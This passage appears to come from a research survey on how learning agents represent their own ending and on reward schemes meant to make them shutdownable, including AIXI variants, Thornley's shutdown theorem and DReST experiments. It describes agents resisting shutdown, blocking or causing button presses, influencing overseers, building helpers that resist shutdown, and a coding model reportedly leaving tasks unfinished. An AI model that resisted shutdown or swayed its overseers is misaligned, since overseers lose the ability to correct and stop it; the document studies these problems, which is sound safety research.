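Joint AIXI does better if its probabilities are normalised, meaning scaled up to sum to one. If it gives a 60% chance to one reward and 10% to the other, with 30% missing, normalisation changes the chances to about 86% and 14%. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised version eventually predicts any deterministic environment correctly, whatever the actions, as long as the inputs never stop. It is an open problem whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance. Normalisation also removes the missing 30%, which represented the agent's expectation that its inputs might end.

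### Agents whose hypotheses include themselves

AIXI is harder to compute than any of its programs, so none of them can contain it. A reflective oracle removes this difference. It is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what a program will probably output, even if that program uses the same device. This could create a paradox if a program used the oracle to find which of two outputs it was more likely to give and then gave the other. The oracle avoids the paradox by answering at random when both outputs are equally likely, as they are for such a program.

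Reflective AIXI considers programs that can consult such an oracle. It is itself such a program, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can approximate its answers with guesses that eventually settle. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. But reflective AIXI still needs unlimited computing power, and there is no obvious reason to prefer any one of the many reflective oracles.

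Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, take a different route with Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy. It keeps one weighted mixture of possible environments, ξ, and another of policies it might be following, ζ. After a history *h*, it chooses

$$a = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

where Q is the expected return from taking action *a* now and afterwards behaving as ζ predicts. Self-AIXI improves only its next action, learns to predict these improvements, and takes them into account in later choices. Catt and colleagues prove that its performance approaches AIXI's under certain assumptions. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in the other two.

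One assumption is that Self-AIXI's real policy is among those it considers. Catt and colleagues left this open, but later work shows that reflective oracles can satisfy it. Another assumption rules out certain mistakes about actions the agent doesn't take. Wyeth objects to this one more strongly and considers it close to assuming the conclusion.

Wyeth's counterexample is an agent that wants to reach another island. It swims well, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Suppose crossing is worth 10, staying 5 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks there is only a 40% chance that it will choose to swim, jumping in has an expected value of 4, which is less than 5, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI would jump in because it assumes that it will carry out its plan. But AIXI also goes back into the radioactive room because of this assumption. An agent that can doubt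 its future actions is therefore better protected from corruption, but it may become too timid.

Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, combines a reflective oracle with joint prediction of actions and inputs. Like Self-AIXI, it plans one step at a time and doesn't assume it will control all its later actions. Wyeth hoped to prove that such an agent acts almost optimally if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing well, but has since marked the proof as broken.

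*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a broader theory of agents that predict their own actions. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that generates both the agent's actions and its inputs. Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about its policy only from actions and its beliefs about the environment only from inputs, but these embedded agents update both together. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the truth. Meulemans and colleagues construct agents that meet this condition, using either reflective oracles or a new alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Wyeth notes in a discussion of the paper, *embedded universal predictive intelligence*, that the two research efforts independently arrived at joint prediction with the truth among the hypotheses.

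Meulemans and colleagues mainly study cooperation between agents, but their approach is also relevant to self-protection. Their agents can learn that similar agents behave similarly in similar situations. If the warehouse robot saw an identical robot lose control of its arms after a fall, it could treat this as evidence about its own arms, which is the inference Bensinger said AIXI can't make.

### Can these agents represent their own ending?

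An agent can model itself in detail and still have no way to predict that its history will stop. The agents differ as follows:

| Agent | Predicts its own actions? | How its ending can appear |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI and hardened AIXI | No | Missing probability, or a final input that repeats forever |
| Joint AIXI | Yes | The same, but only a repeating input after normalisation |
| Reflective AIXI | Its policy is among its hypotheses | A repeating input |
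| Self-AIXI | Yes, separately from the environment | Depends on the environments its designers include |
| Embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues | Yes, together with the environment | A repeating input |

Reflective AIXI has no missing probability because the oracle fills it in. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls this the completion of a program's predictions. Suppose a program correctly models the robot's camera cable breaking and then outputs nothing. The completed version still assigns probabilities to further inputs, which could include ordinary images and rewards. The oracle also can't reliably detect that the program has stopped. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* proves that no program can use a reflective oracle to determine for every other program whether it halts.

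Meulemans and colleagues define a universe by the probabilities it gives to infinite sequences, so their basic setup doesn't allow a history that stops. A universe can still produce an input meaning "ended", with zero reward, and repeat it forever. Martin and colleagues proved that such a death state gives every policy the same value as missing probability does, so representing death this way needn't make the agent reckless. But the agent must still consider the hypothesis that predicts the repeating input likely enough to affect its choices, the point that Bensinger and Cyan disputed.

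Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's space-time embedded intelligence represents destruction more directly. In its most extreme version, the agent is just a set of bits in the computation that runs the world, and the world can overwrite them. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this seems to capture every problem that arises from an agent being part of its world, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can explain much about intelligence.

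*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) takes the opposite approach with AIQI, an agent that doesn't model its environment. AIQI learns to predict its return over a fixed number of future steps, rounded down to one of a limited set of values. If it predicts over 50 steps and an action destroys it after 20, it never observes the full return for that action. Its experience therefore contains full returns only for actions that it survived by at least 50 steps.

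## What a learner can infer from having survived so far

No agent with a single life has its own ending in its data, and AIQI's missing records are one case of this problem. Such an agent can still learn something from having survived so far, but the lesson may be dangerous.

### Surviving a risk makes it look smaller

Suppose part of the warehouse floor is rotten, and each trip across it has a 10% chance of destroying the robot. Martin and colleagues compare a hypothesis that includes such a risk with a safe twin, the normalised version of the same hypothesis. Whichever camera image arrives next, the risky hypothesis gave it only nine-tenths as much probability as the twin did. Each survived trip therefore multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis against the twin by 0.9. After *n* trips with a chance of death L on each,

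$$\frac{w_{\text{risky}}(n)}{w_{\text{safe}}(n)} = (1 - L)^n \, \frac{w_{\text{risky}}(0)}{w_{\text{safe}}(0)}$$

where *w* is the weight the agent gives to a hypothesis. Twenty trips reduce the odds to 0.9²⁰, or about 12% of their starting value. If the robot began with even odds and considered only these two hypotheses, its estimate of the chance of dying on the next trip falls from 5% to about 1.1%. The true chance is still 10%.

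Theorem 10 of the paper states that these odds never rise, whatever the agent sees. A creaking board may support the rotten-floor hypothesis over others, but the twin predicts the same creak and gains at least as much support. Only the agent's death would favour the risky hypothesis over its twin, and the agent can't observe that.

The agent's starting weights therefore matter a lot, and they depend on the dispute between Bensinger and Cyan about program length. Suppose the twin needs 20 extra bits for the instruction to rescale the probabilities. The odds then start at about a million to one in favour of the risky hypothesis, and the robot must survive about 132 trips before they are even. Only about one robot in a million would last that long on the rotten floor. But if predicting an ending takes the extra bits, as Bensinger argues, the robot starts out almost sure that it is safe, and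 every trip makes it surer.

In a world with no risk of death, AIXI's estimate of that risk tends to zero in the long run, as it should (Theorem 9). In a risky world, the estimate also tends to zero along the sequence of actions AIXI actually takes (Theorem 11). This second result requires the safe twin to be among the agent's hypotheses, and its proof relies on AIXI's particular starting weights. With a constant 10% risk, a robot survives only ten trips on average and none lives to reach the limit, so the gradual loss of caution matters more in practice.

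### Whether the inference is a mistake

Martin and colleagues attribute the result to an observation selection effect: the agent sees only the histories in which it lives. Philosophers have argued over the same effect in estimates of human extinction. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote in 2010 that the historical record should give us no confidence about the probability of events that would certainly have wiped us out. Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. A Martian who watched the Earth for many generations and saw no fatal eruption would conclude that such eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that people on Earth should draw the same conclusion, even though they couldn't have observed a fatal eruption in their own past.

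Thomas's view fits the robots. If 1,000 of them start on rotten floors and 1,000 on sound ones, about 122 of the first group and all of the second are still running after 20 trips. A survivor that doesn't know which floor it is on should put the chance that it is rotten at 122 in 1,122, or about 11%, which is what Bayes' rule gave. Every survivor on a rotten floor therefore underestimates its risk, even though its reasoning is correct. An engineer who could count the 878 wrecks would estimate the risk accurately.

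### Dangers the agent never tests

Survival changes the odds only when the agent has taken a risk. In an example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. An agent that never jumps faces no risk, so surviving each step leaves the odds unchanged. The robot could pass an open lift shaft ten thousand times and become confident that it will go on living, yet still consider the fall exactly as deadly as it did at the start.

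This protects the robot only if its original belief was strong enough to keep it away from the shaft. The same mechanism also preserves false fears. If the robot wrongly believes that a ramp is deadly, it will never use the ramp and so never learn that the belief is wrong.

### What it costs to try everything

Designers might want a guarantee that the agent eventually overcomes such false fears. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show a drawback of one such guarantee, strong asymptotic optimality. An agent meets this standard if, in every computable environment, its expected return approaches the best return still available from its current situation. The standard does not penalize earlier mistakes, so an agent trapped where all actions are equally bad counts as optimal.

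According to the theorem, any given event either happens to such an agent or becomes inaccessible, with probability one. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either dies or reaches a point after which it has no recognisable, recurring opportunity to die. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that reaches this point incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world can nearly always find a way to destroy itself.

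The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the agent stops trying some course of action, such as walking into the shaft, after *n* attempts. There is a computable world that matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after attempt *n* + 1. The agent would fall short of optimal in that world if it never made that attempt, so it has to keep trying. If every attempt has at least a 1% chance of killing it, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 attempts and at most 0.7% after 500.

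The theorem assumes that the real world offers no course of action whose value approaches the maximum, because an agent that had found one could safely stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the result holds for three known agents with guarantees of this kind even without the assumption. A weaker guarantee, which requires good performance only on average over time, leads to a similar result.

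The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. It explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward. In one example, a simplified agent can always take a reward of 0.5, or try an action that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. It thinks there is an even chance that the action will always give 0. Trying it once at the start raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries at step 100 and gets 0, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, less than the guaranteed 0.5, so it stops trying. AIXI might leave the anvil alone for the same reason, but whether it does depends on its starting weights and on what it has seen.

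### Asking a mentor

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a choice between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell in advance which is which. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result without outside information.

Cohen and colleagues propose to get that information from a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, doesn't explore on its own. It lets the mentor choose its actions when it expects to learn enough from doing so, and otherwise takes the action it currently rates best. They prove that the chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The proof assumes that the mentor's real policy and the real environment are among Mentee's hypotheses. The result doesn't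 make Mentee safe overall, because it can still generalise badly and do something fatal when it isn't deferring.

In a test on a ten-by-ten grid, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to it in about 7% of steps and got more reward than both the mentor and the three agents that explored for themselves. But the traps gave a reward of −30 at every later step, so the agents could observe the punishment. They also knew from the start that traps might exist. The test shows that a guide can help in a dangerous place, but not that an agent can learn about an ending it can't observe.

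Plaut and colleagues prove a stronger result that counts early mistakes. Their agent asks a mentor for help whenever a situation is too unlike those it has seen. Over time, both its average loss compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help fall towards zero. But the guaranteed improvement can be very slow. If ten numbers describe each situation, halving the guaranteed average loss takes about four million times as many steps. The agent must also be able to judge which situations are alike, but a corroded memory chip may look much like a sound one.

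### Training on many endings

Ordinary training provides the evidence that the survivors on the rotten floor lacked, because the weights outlast each run and the training process has records of runs that ended badly.

One example is Cart-Pole, a standard test problem described in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016). The agent observes the position and speed of a cart and the angle and angular speed of a pole standing on it, and pushes the cart left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays upright, and the episode ends when the pole falls.

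Suppose the pole leans to the right. In one run the agent pushes left and the pole falls after 20 steps. In another it pushes right and the pole stays up for 100. With a reward of 1 per step, no discounting and a baseline of 60, a policy-gradient update scores the first run −40 and the second +40, so pushing right becomes more likely. The scores differ only because the runs ended at different times. The network has learned to avoid termination, but it only needs to learn which way to push when the pole leans. None of its four inputs indicates that an episode has ended, and it doesn't have to predict what happens afterwards.

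Success at surviving can also weaken an agent's caution through forgetting rather than inference. Lipton and colleagues built a game in which a player earns more the higher it stands on a hill but dies if it steps over the edge. The Atari algorithm DQN soon learned to turn back in time. As falls became rare in its training data, its estimates of the return near the edge drifted, and it started walking off again. On Cart-Pole, the same algorithm eventually failed at a constant rate.

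One proposed remedy is a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe is near and lowers the estimated return when it is. It trains on a permanent store of the situations that came before past catastrophes. With this addition, agents in the hill game stopped dying within 14 runs. In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent scored more but died about as often as it did without the second network.

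### Throwing away the runs that ended early

Training can also recreate the survivors' blind spot if developers discard the wrong data. Developers usually limit the length of a language model's answers during training, which cuts off any answer that reaches the limit. *DAPO* (2025) points out that punishing these answers can penalise sound reasoning just for being long. Leaving them out of the updates made training more stable and raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 30% to 36%.

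In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) found a danger in excluding unfinished answers from training. Their algorithm trains both a policy and a critic, a network that estimates the expected reward. When they excluded unfinished answers from the training of both, the reward for finished answers rose, but the share of unfinished answers approached 100%. In a simplified setting, they prove that this training maximises the average reward among finished answers and does nothing to encourage finishing.

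Suppose a careful style of reasoning always finishes and is right half the time, while a sprawling style finishes only 10% of the time, but 90% of the answers it finishes are right. The careful style solves 50% of the problems and the sprawling one 9%. Training that uses only finished answers still favours the sprawling style, because its finished answers are right more often.

Putting the unfinished answers back into the critic's data reduced the problem, though training still had a sudden setback late in the run. *VL Norm* (2025) reports a related effect with an algorithm that has no critic. Of the methods compared, the one that excluded overlong answers produced the longest answers, probably because nothing penalised overlong answers.

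### When the agent can't see the end coming

Even when training keeps every run, an agent may be unable to tell that its episode is about to end. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a game of fixed length. The agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump, which earns 1 but then loses it 1 at every remaining step. In a five-step game, jumping on the last step returns 1 and jumping on the first returns −3. An agent that can see how many steps remain learns to wait until the last step and then jump. For an agent that can't, every step before the jump looks the same, and the best policy is never to jump.

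Hidden time limits also distort what an agent learns about places. If it stays at its starting point for a whole episode of *T* steps, it may infer from its data that each step there has a 1/*T* chance of ending the episode. If it always moves away at once, the starting point appears completely safe. The time limit doesn't depend on where the agent is, but the agent can't tell that from its data.

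Pardo and colleagues offer two remedies, depending on whether the real task has a time limit. If it does, designers should give the agent the remaining time as an input. In a driving game where overtaking carried a 10% risk of a crash, an agent with this input learned to overtake more or less readily depending on the time and distance it had left. A simulated one-legged robot given the same input learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, because a fall after that would not reduce its reward.

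If the limit exists only to make training convenient, the algorithm should add the estimated return from beyond it, as in the warehouse robot's interrupted run. The one-legged robot, trained this way on 200-step episodes, could hop for at least a million steps. *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for the widely used toolkit Gymnasium, now instructs developers to treat true endings and time-outs differently. This second remedy teaches the agent to act as though the time limit didn't exist, so whether a policy takes account of an ending can depend on one line of training code.

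Language models can sometimes estimate how much room is left in their context window, the amount of text they can work with at once, but their estimates can be wrong. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, observed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it seemed to believe it was running out of room, even when plenty remained (also reported by Fortune, 2025). Cognition gives no measurements, and running out of context is not a shutdown, but the behaviour resembles that of an agent with a faulty clock.

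### Where learning across episodes runs out

Training can use only the endings that occurred during it and left a record. Thousands of simulated falls can teach the warehouse robot to avoid lift shafts, but they contain nothing about the cleaning fluid that corrodes its memory. If the robot's policy only links certain images to certain movements, the robot will avoid a new danger only when it looks like an old one. Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet situations that their laboratory training didn't cover.

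Collecting data after deployment helps only if the data include the failures. Suppose a company trains its next model on logs that robots upload when they return to base. The robots that the fluid destroyed never return, so the logs show only harmless contact with it. The company would be training only on survivors, as Zhou and colleagues did when they discarded unfinished answers. Having the robots send their logs continuously would fix this, if somebody marked which robots had stopped and why.

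A shutdown after deployment usually leads to no update, so what the agent does as one approaches depends on what it learned earlier. The pole-balancing network has no input that shows a hand reaching for the power switch, so it neither resists nor helps. But if an operator's emergency stops cut short a robot's training runs while they were earning positive rewards, training favoured behaviour that kept the operator away from the button, and the robot may repeat that behaviour in the warehouse.

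## Reward schemes meant to stop agents resisting shutdown

Ordinary rewards can teach a robot to keep its operator away from the stop button. Some theorists argue that most rewards give an agent an incentive to keep running, and others have looked for rewards that would remove that incentive.

### Counting the rewards that favour staying on

In 2021, Alexander Turner and several colleagues proved that under most reward functions, an agent does better by staying on. Their model treats shutdown as a state the agent can't leave. Suppose the warehouse robot can switch itself off or drive to any of three bays, and can't change its choice afterwards. The four options have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in any order. The best policy is to choose the option with reward 4, which is a bay in 18 of the 24 possible orders and switching off in the other 6.

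The general theorem compares the futures that two actions leave open. Suppose the first action's futures include a relabelled copy of all of the second's, and the agent can't reach either set in another way. Then, whatever the discount factor, at least as many orderings of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second.

This theorem is about optimal policies, and Turner later argued that trained networks need not maximise reward. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the argument to agents that have learned a reward function that fits their training. They assume that training does not constrain the learned reward for states the agent never visited. In a new situation, the agent can shut down or go to a state it can revisit. If a learned reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the rewards of the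 shutdown state and the revisitable state makes shutdown the worse choice, because the agent can collect the revisitable state's reward repeatedly. Both reward functions fit the training equally well, and each additional revisitable state adds another reward function that favours staying on.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the count depends on how the designers define the states. Suppose they replace the off state with a "Dreamland" of ten harmless states, where the robot can only count sheep and which it can never leave. The highest reward now falls in Dreamland in 10 cases out of 13, so by the same reasoning most robots would go there. If so, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But if the prediction is wrong because a sensible agent would value Dreamland about as much as being off, the number of states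 is a poor guide to what agents will do.

Thorstad also doubts that training could easily have produced the reordered rewards. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have ended up with those values swapped. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad objects similarly to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one, even if its training included no albino snakes.

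These objections seriously weaken the counting argument as a forecast about trained agents. They matter less for an agent that actually maximises a reward that is never negative, because zero reward forever is then the worst possible outcome, however many states the model has.

### A theorem about the shutdown button

Elliott Thornley, also a philosopher, proved a result in 2024 that doesn't rely on counting. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause the pressing. Suppose the warehouse robot expects 100 if nobody presses the button and 0 if somebody does:

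| Action | Chance that somebody presses the button | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 50% | 50 |
| Prevent the pressing | 10% | 90 |
| Cause the pressing | 90% | 10 |

The robot prevents the button from being pressed. If it expected −100 from continuing, it would cause the button to be pressed instead. Thornley proves that any agent that meets six conditions will reliably choose to prevent the press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and to cause the press if it prefers what happens when the button is pressed.

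Most of the conditions, such as transitivity, are standard in decision theory. The important one for this dispute is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Designers could try to train an aversion to tampering, but Thornley argues that it would be hard to make this reliable.

Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but still drop it when its owner tells it to. A request can change an agent's beliefs, because people who ask an agent to stop have probably seen something wrong. Suppose the request convinces the robot that carrying on has an 80% chance of gaining 100 and a 20% chance of losing 1,000. Carrying on is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120, and the robot prefers to shut down. An agent that cares about people's wishes may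 also value complying for its own sake, which violates Thornley's condition about tampering.

The reply about beliefs works only if the danger affects something the agent values. Suppose the operator asks a robot to shut down because a storage rack is about to collapse, but the robot's reward comes from a pressure sensor on a different shelf. The request then gives the robot no reason to expect less reward. Thorstad recognises that an agent with no concern for human preferences would escape both objections, but thinks that anyone who expects such agents must argue for that separately. Thorstad is also mainly concerned with a narrower question than Thornley, which is whether agents would refuse to stop when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. An agent could stop in those cases and still resist shutdown when less was at stake.

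### Compensating an agent for shutdown, or making shutdown its goal

Thornley's theorem doesn't apply to an agent that has no preference about whether it is shut down. Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference is one way to build such an agent. The designers add a correction to the agent's utility so that shutting down is always worth exactly as much as continuing, and the agent gains nothing by blocking the shutdown button. If the agent expects a utility of 100 from continuing, it gets 100 for shutting down, and if a new contract raises the expected utility of continuing to 150, it gets 150 for shutting down.

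*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) points out that a compensated agent behaves as though nobody will ever shut it down. Suppose a robot's operator will almost certainly switch it off tonight. The robot can deliver parcels worth 20 today or spend the day rearranging shelves so that it can deliver parcels worth 100 tomorrow. Compensation would cover the lost 100, so the robot rearranges the shelves. For the same reason, it has no incentive to keep its stop button working. The compensation proposal also specifies a utility function without explaining how to train an agent to have it.

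Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggest making shutdown the agent's goal and useful work the way to reach it. Martin and colleagues had proposed something similar, using negative rewards to make shutting down worth more to the agent than continuing to run for any length of time. Such a scheme could act as a tripwire. Designers would prevent the agent from shutting itself down, and if it became capable enough to get past their barriers, it would switch itself off.

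According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), an agent of this kind seeks shutdown immediately if it can. It therefore does useful work only while its designers can keep it away from the shutdown button. Thornley's theorem also predicts that it will try to get the button pressed, and frightening or harming people might be an effective way to do that. With negative rewards, it would also have a reason to prevent anyone from restarting it.

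### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). The length of a trajectory, or run, is the time until shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths. Here, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

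Under POST, the warehouse robot would always choose a one-hour run with three deliveries over a one-hour run with two. It would choose at random between a one-hour run with two deliveries and a two-hour run with four, and would still do so if the longer run offered five. An agent that was indifferent between the two-delivery and four-delivery runs would take the longer one as soon as it offered anything extra. Utility indifference therefore needs an exact tie, whereas a POST agent's lack of preference persists when one run is made slightly better.

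POST leaves some pairs of runs unranked, which violates completeness, the first of the five axioms in Bowling and colleagues' theorem. An ordinary reward for a single run therefore cannot express POST, so the training scheme has to compare several runs.

Thornley argues that choosing randomly between fixed lengths would not make a competent agent resist shutdown half the time, because outside the laboratory it never faces such a choice. Whatever it does, shutdown might come early or late, and resisting only changes the chances. It therefore chooses between lotteries that include the same possible lengths, and POST allows preferences between those.

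The next step is to assume that competent agents won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes when they have no preference between them. Thornley gives the example of a customer whose free ice cream depends on the spin of a wheel. If the customer has no preference between the flavours, they have no reason to bribe the shopkeeper to make one more likely. Similarly, a POST agent has no preference between runs of different lengths, so it won't give anything up to make a longer run more likely. Thornley calls this neutrality.

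Thornley illustrates neutrality with an agent that cares only about making paperclips, but the same numbers work for parcels. Resisting shutdown costs the robot one delivery at the start:

| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Parcels if shutdown is early | Parcels if shutdown is late | Expected parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

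An agent that maximises expected parcels resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the choices separately for each possible shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gets it one more parcel than resisting, whether shutdown comes early or late, so it always allows shutdown. Resistance nearly always uses some time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal, and Thornley argues that neutral agents will therefore almost never resist.

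Neutrality doesn't settle every choice. Suppose the agent can earn a dollar now or prepare to earn three dollars later. Earning now is better if shutdown comes early, and preparing is better if it comes late. With some further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, by which the agent chooses X over Y whenever

$$\sum_{l} u_l(X) > \sum_{l} u_l(Y)$$

where *l* runs over the possible lengths and u_l(X) is the expected utility of X if the run has length *l*. Ordinary expected utility would multiply each term by the probability of that length, but here those probabilities are missing. The agent behaves like someone who is certain that nothing they do will affect when they die. Earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and preparing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent prepares. Designers can also change the relative scale of the utilities so that it acts as though early shutdown were unlikely.

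### When a neutral agent might still resist

A neutral agent can block shutdown by accident. For example, a robot may put a new shelf in front of the stop button if that is the most convenient place. To address this, Thornley proposes providing several independent ways to shut the agent down.

The case is harder when surviving is evidence of something good. Suppose the robot thinks that if it resists and survives, it must be very powerful and will probably deliver 10 parcels. Resisting would then score 0 + 10, compared with 1 + 3 for allowing shutdown. Thornley replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the robot would prefer a token effort that barely changes its chances of survival. That seems plausible for this example, but it depends on what the agent believes about itself, which designers may not know.

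Neutral agents can also "manage the news". In Thornley's example, an agent will soon learn whether a profitable opportunity exists. If one exists, early shutdown is likely. The agent can build a helper in advance that will resist shutdown only if the opportunity exists. A larger share of its long runs will then be profitable, which raises its expected earnings in a long run from $2.50 to $3.33 without creating any new opportunities. A neutral agent therefore builds the helper if it is free, but not if it costs a dollar. Thornley expects neutral agents to avoid most such arrangements because they use up resources, and hopes that people will notice the rest, since a neutral agent won't spend resources on hiding them either.

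### How DReST rewards variety

The reward that Thornley and several colleagues designed to train POST is Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent repeats the same task many times, and each repetition is a mini-episode. The reward for collecting a coin of value *c* in mini-episode *i* is

$$r(c) = \lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}} \left(\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here *a* is how many times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The number *m* is the greatest total value of coins the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose.

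Suppose the agent can either reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and then reach a coin worth 4. Dividing the coin's value by *m* gives a reward of 2/2 without the delay and 4/4 with it, so delaying shutdown brings no extra reward. If the agent delays shutdown but collects only the smaller coin, its reward is 2/4. The agent therefore has a reason to collect as much as it can in the time available, but no reason to delay shutdown.

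Equal rewards alone would let the agent settle on one length, so the power of λ reduces the reward for repeating a choice. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, the multiplier changes as follows:

| Earlier choices | Multiplier for another short run | Multiplier for a long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One short | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Two short | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| One short and one long | 1 | 1 |

Over 32 mini-episodes, an agent that always chooses the same length earns a total reward of about 15.9, even if it always collects the best coin. An agent that chooses either length with equal probability earns about 32.7 on average. Strict alternation would earn slightly more, 32.9, but the agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected return chooses each length with equal probability and collects the best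 coins available at that length.

A program can measure the length of a run exactly, so DReST avoids one common problem with proxies. Thornley therefore hopes that POST will be easier to train than good values, so that an agent that learned the wrong goal would still let people shut it down. Nobody has yet compared how well POST and good values carry over to new situations.

### Experiments with coins and buttons

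In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tried DReST on simple agents that learned by REINFORCE to move around a small grid. The agents learned to collect coins effectively and to vary the length of their runs, but each trained on only one grid, so the experiment couldn't show whether the behaviour would carry over to new grids.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 with new layouts. They measured two things. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the Shannon entropy of its choice of length:

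$$\text{neutrality} = -\sum_{l} P(l)\,\log_2 P(l)$$

With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split about 0.47, and a fixed choice 0. The averages over five training runs were as follows:

| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness on training grids | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
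| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.769 |

With both A2C and PPO, which are policy-gradient methods, the DReST agents kept varying their choices on new grids, about as much as an agent that chose one length 79% of the time. They also collected a larger share of the coins on those grids than the ordinary agents did. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices kept the network from memorising its training grids. Tuning may also have helped, because they tried 48 combinations of settings for PPO with DReST and only 18 for PPO with the ordinary reward.

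They then turned the task into multiple-choice questions for Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. One option was to take a low-value coin without pressing the button, and another was to press it and take a high-value coin. The other three options wasted an opportunity. After training on 400 prompts, the model answered 1,000 new prompts in which the coins were worth more. When trained with the ordinary reward, it always pressed the button and took the high-value coin. When trained with DReST, it did this 436 times, took the low-value coin without pressing the button 564 times, and never chose a wasteful option.

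A further test came closer to real shutdown resistance. In one example, a human overseer will probably shut the agent down early, but the agent can influence the decision:

| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Coins if early | Coins if late | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseer alone | 90% | 21 | 46 | 23.5 |
| Influence the overseer | 25% | 8 | 30 | 24.5 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward chose to influence the overseer in 91% of 100 prompts, and the DReST model did so in 47%. A neutral agent would never choose this, since influencing the overseer yields fewer coins whether the run is short or long. Because 47% is close to chance, the DReST model may have learned only to choose at random when a question offers a short run and a long one, and not to refuse to give up coins to change the odds of each. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether agents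 trained for POST go on to satisfy Neutrality+, which the safety argument requires.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that POST makes agents much less useful. In the example with coins worth 2 and 4, an ordinary agent always collects the 4, while a fully neutral one collects 3 on average. If the later coin is worth 100, the averages are 100 and 51. The loss can be as large as the difference between the coins. Both agents still score 1 on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because it doesn't count coins the agent could have reached by staying on longer.

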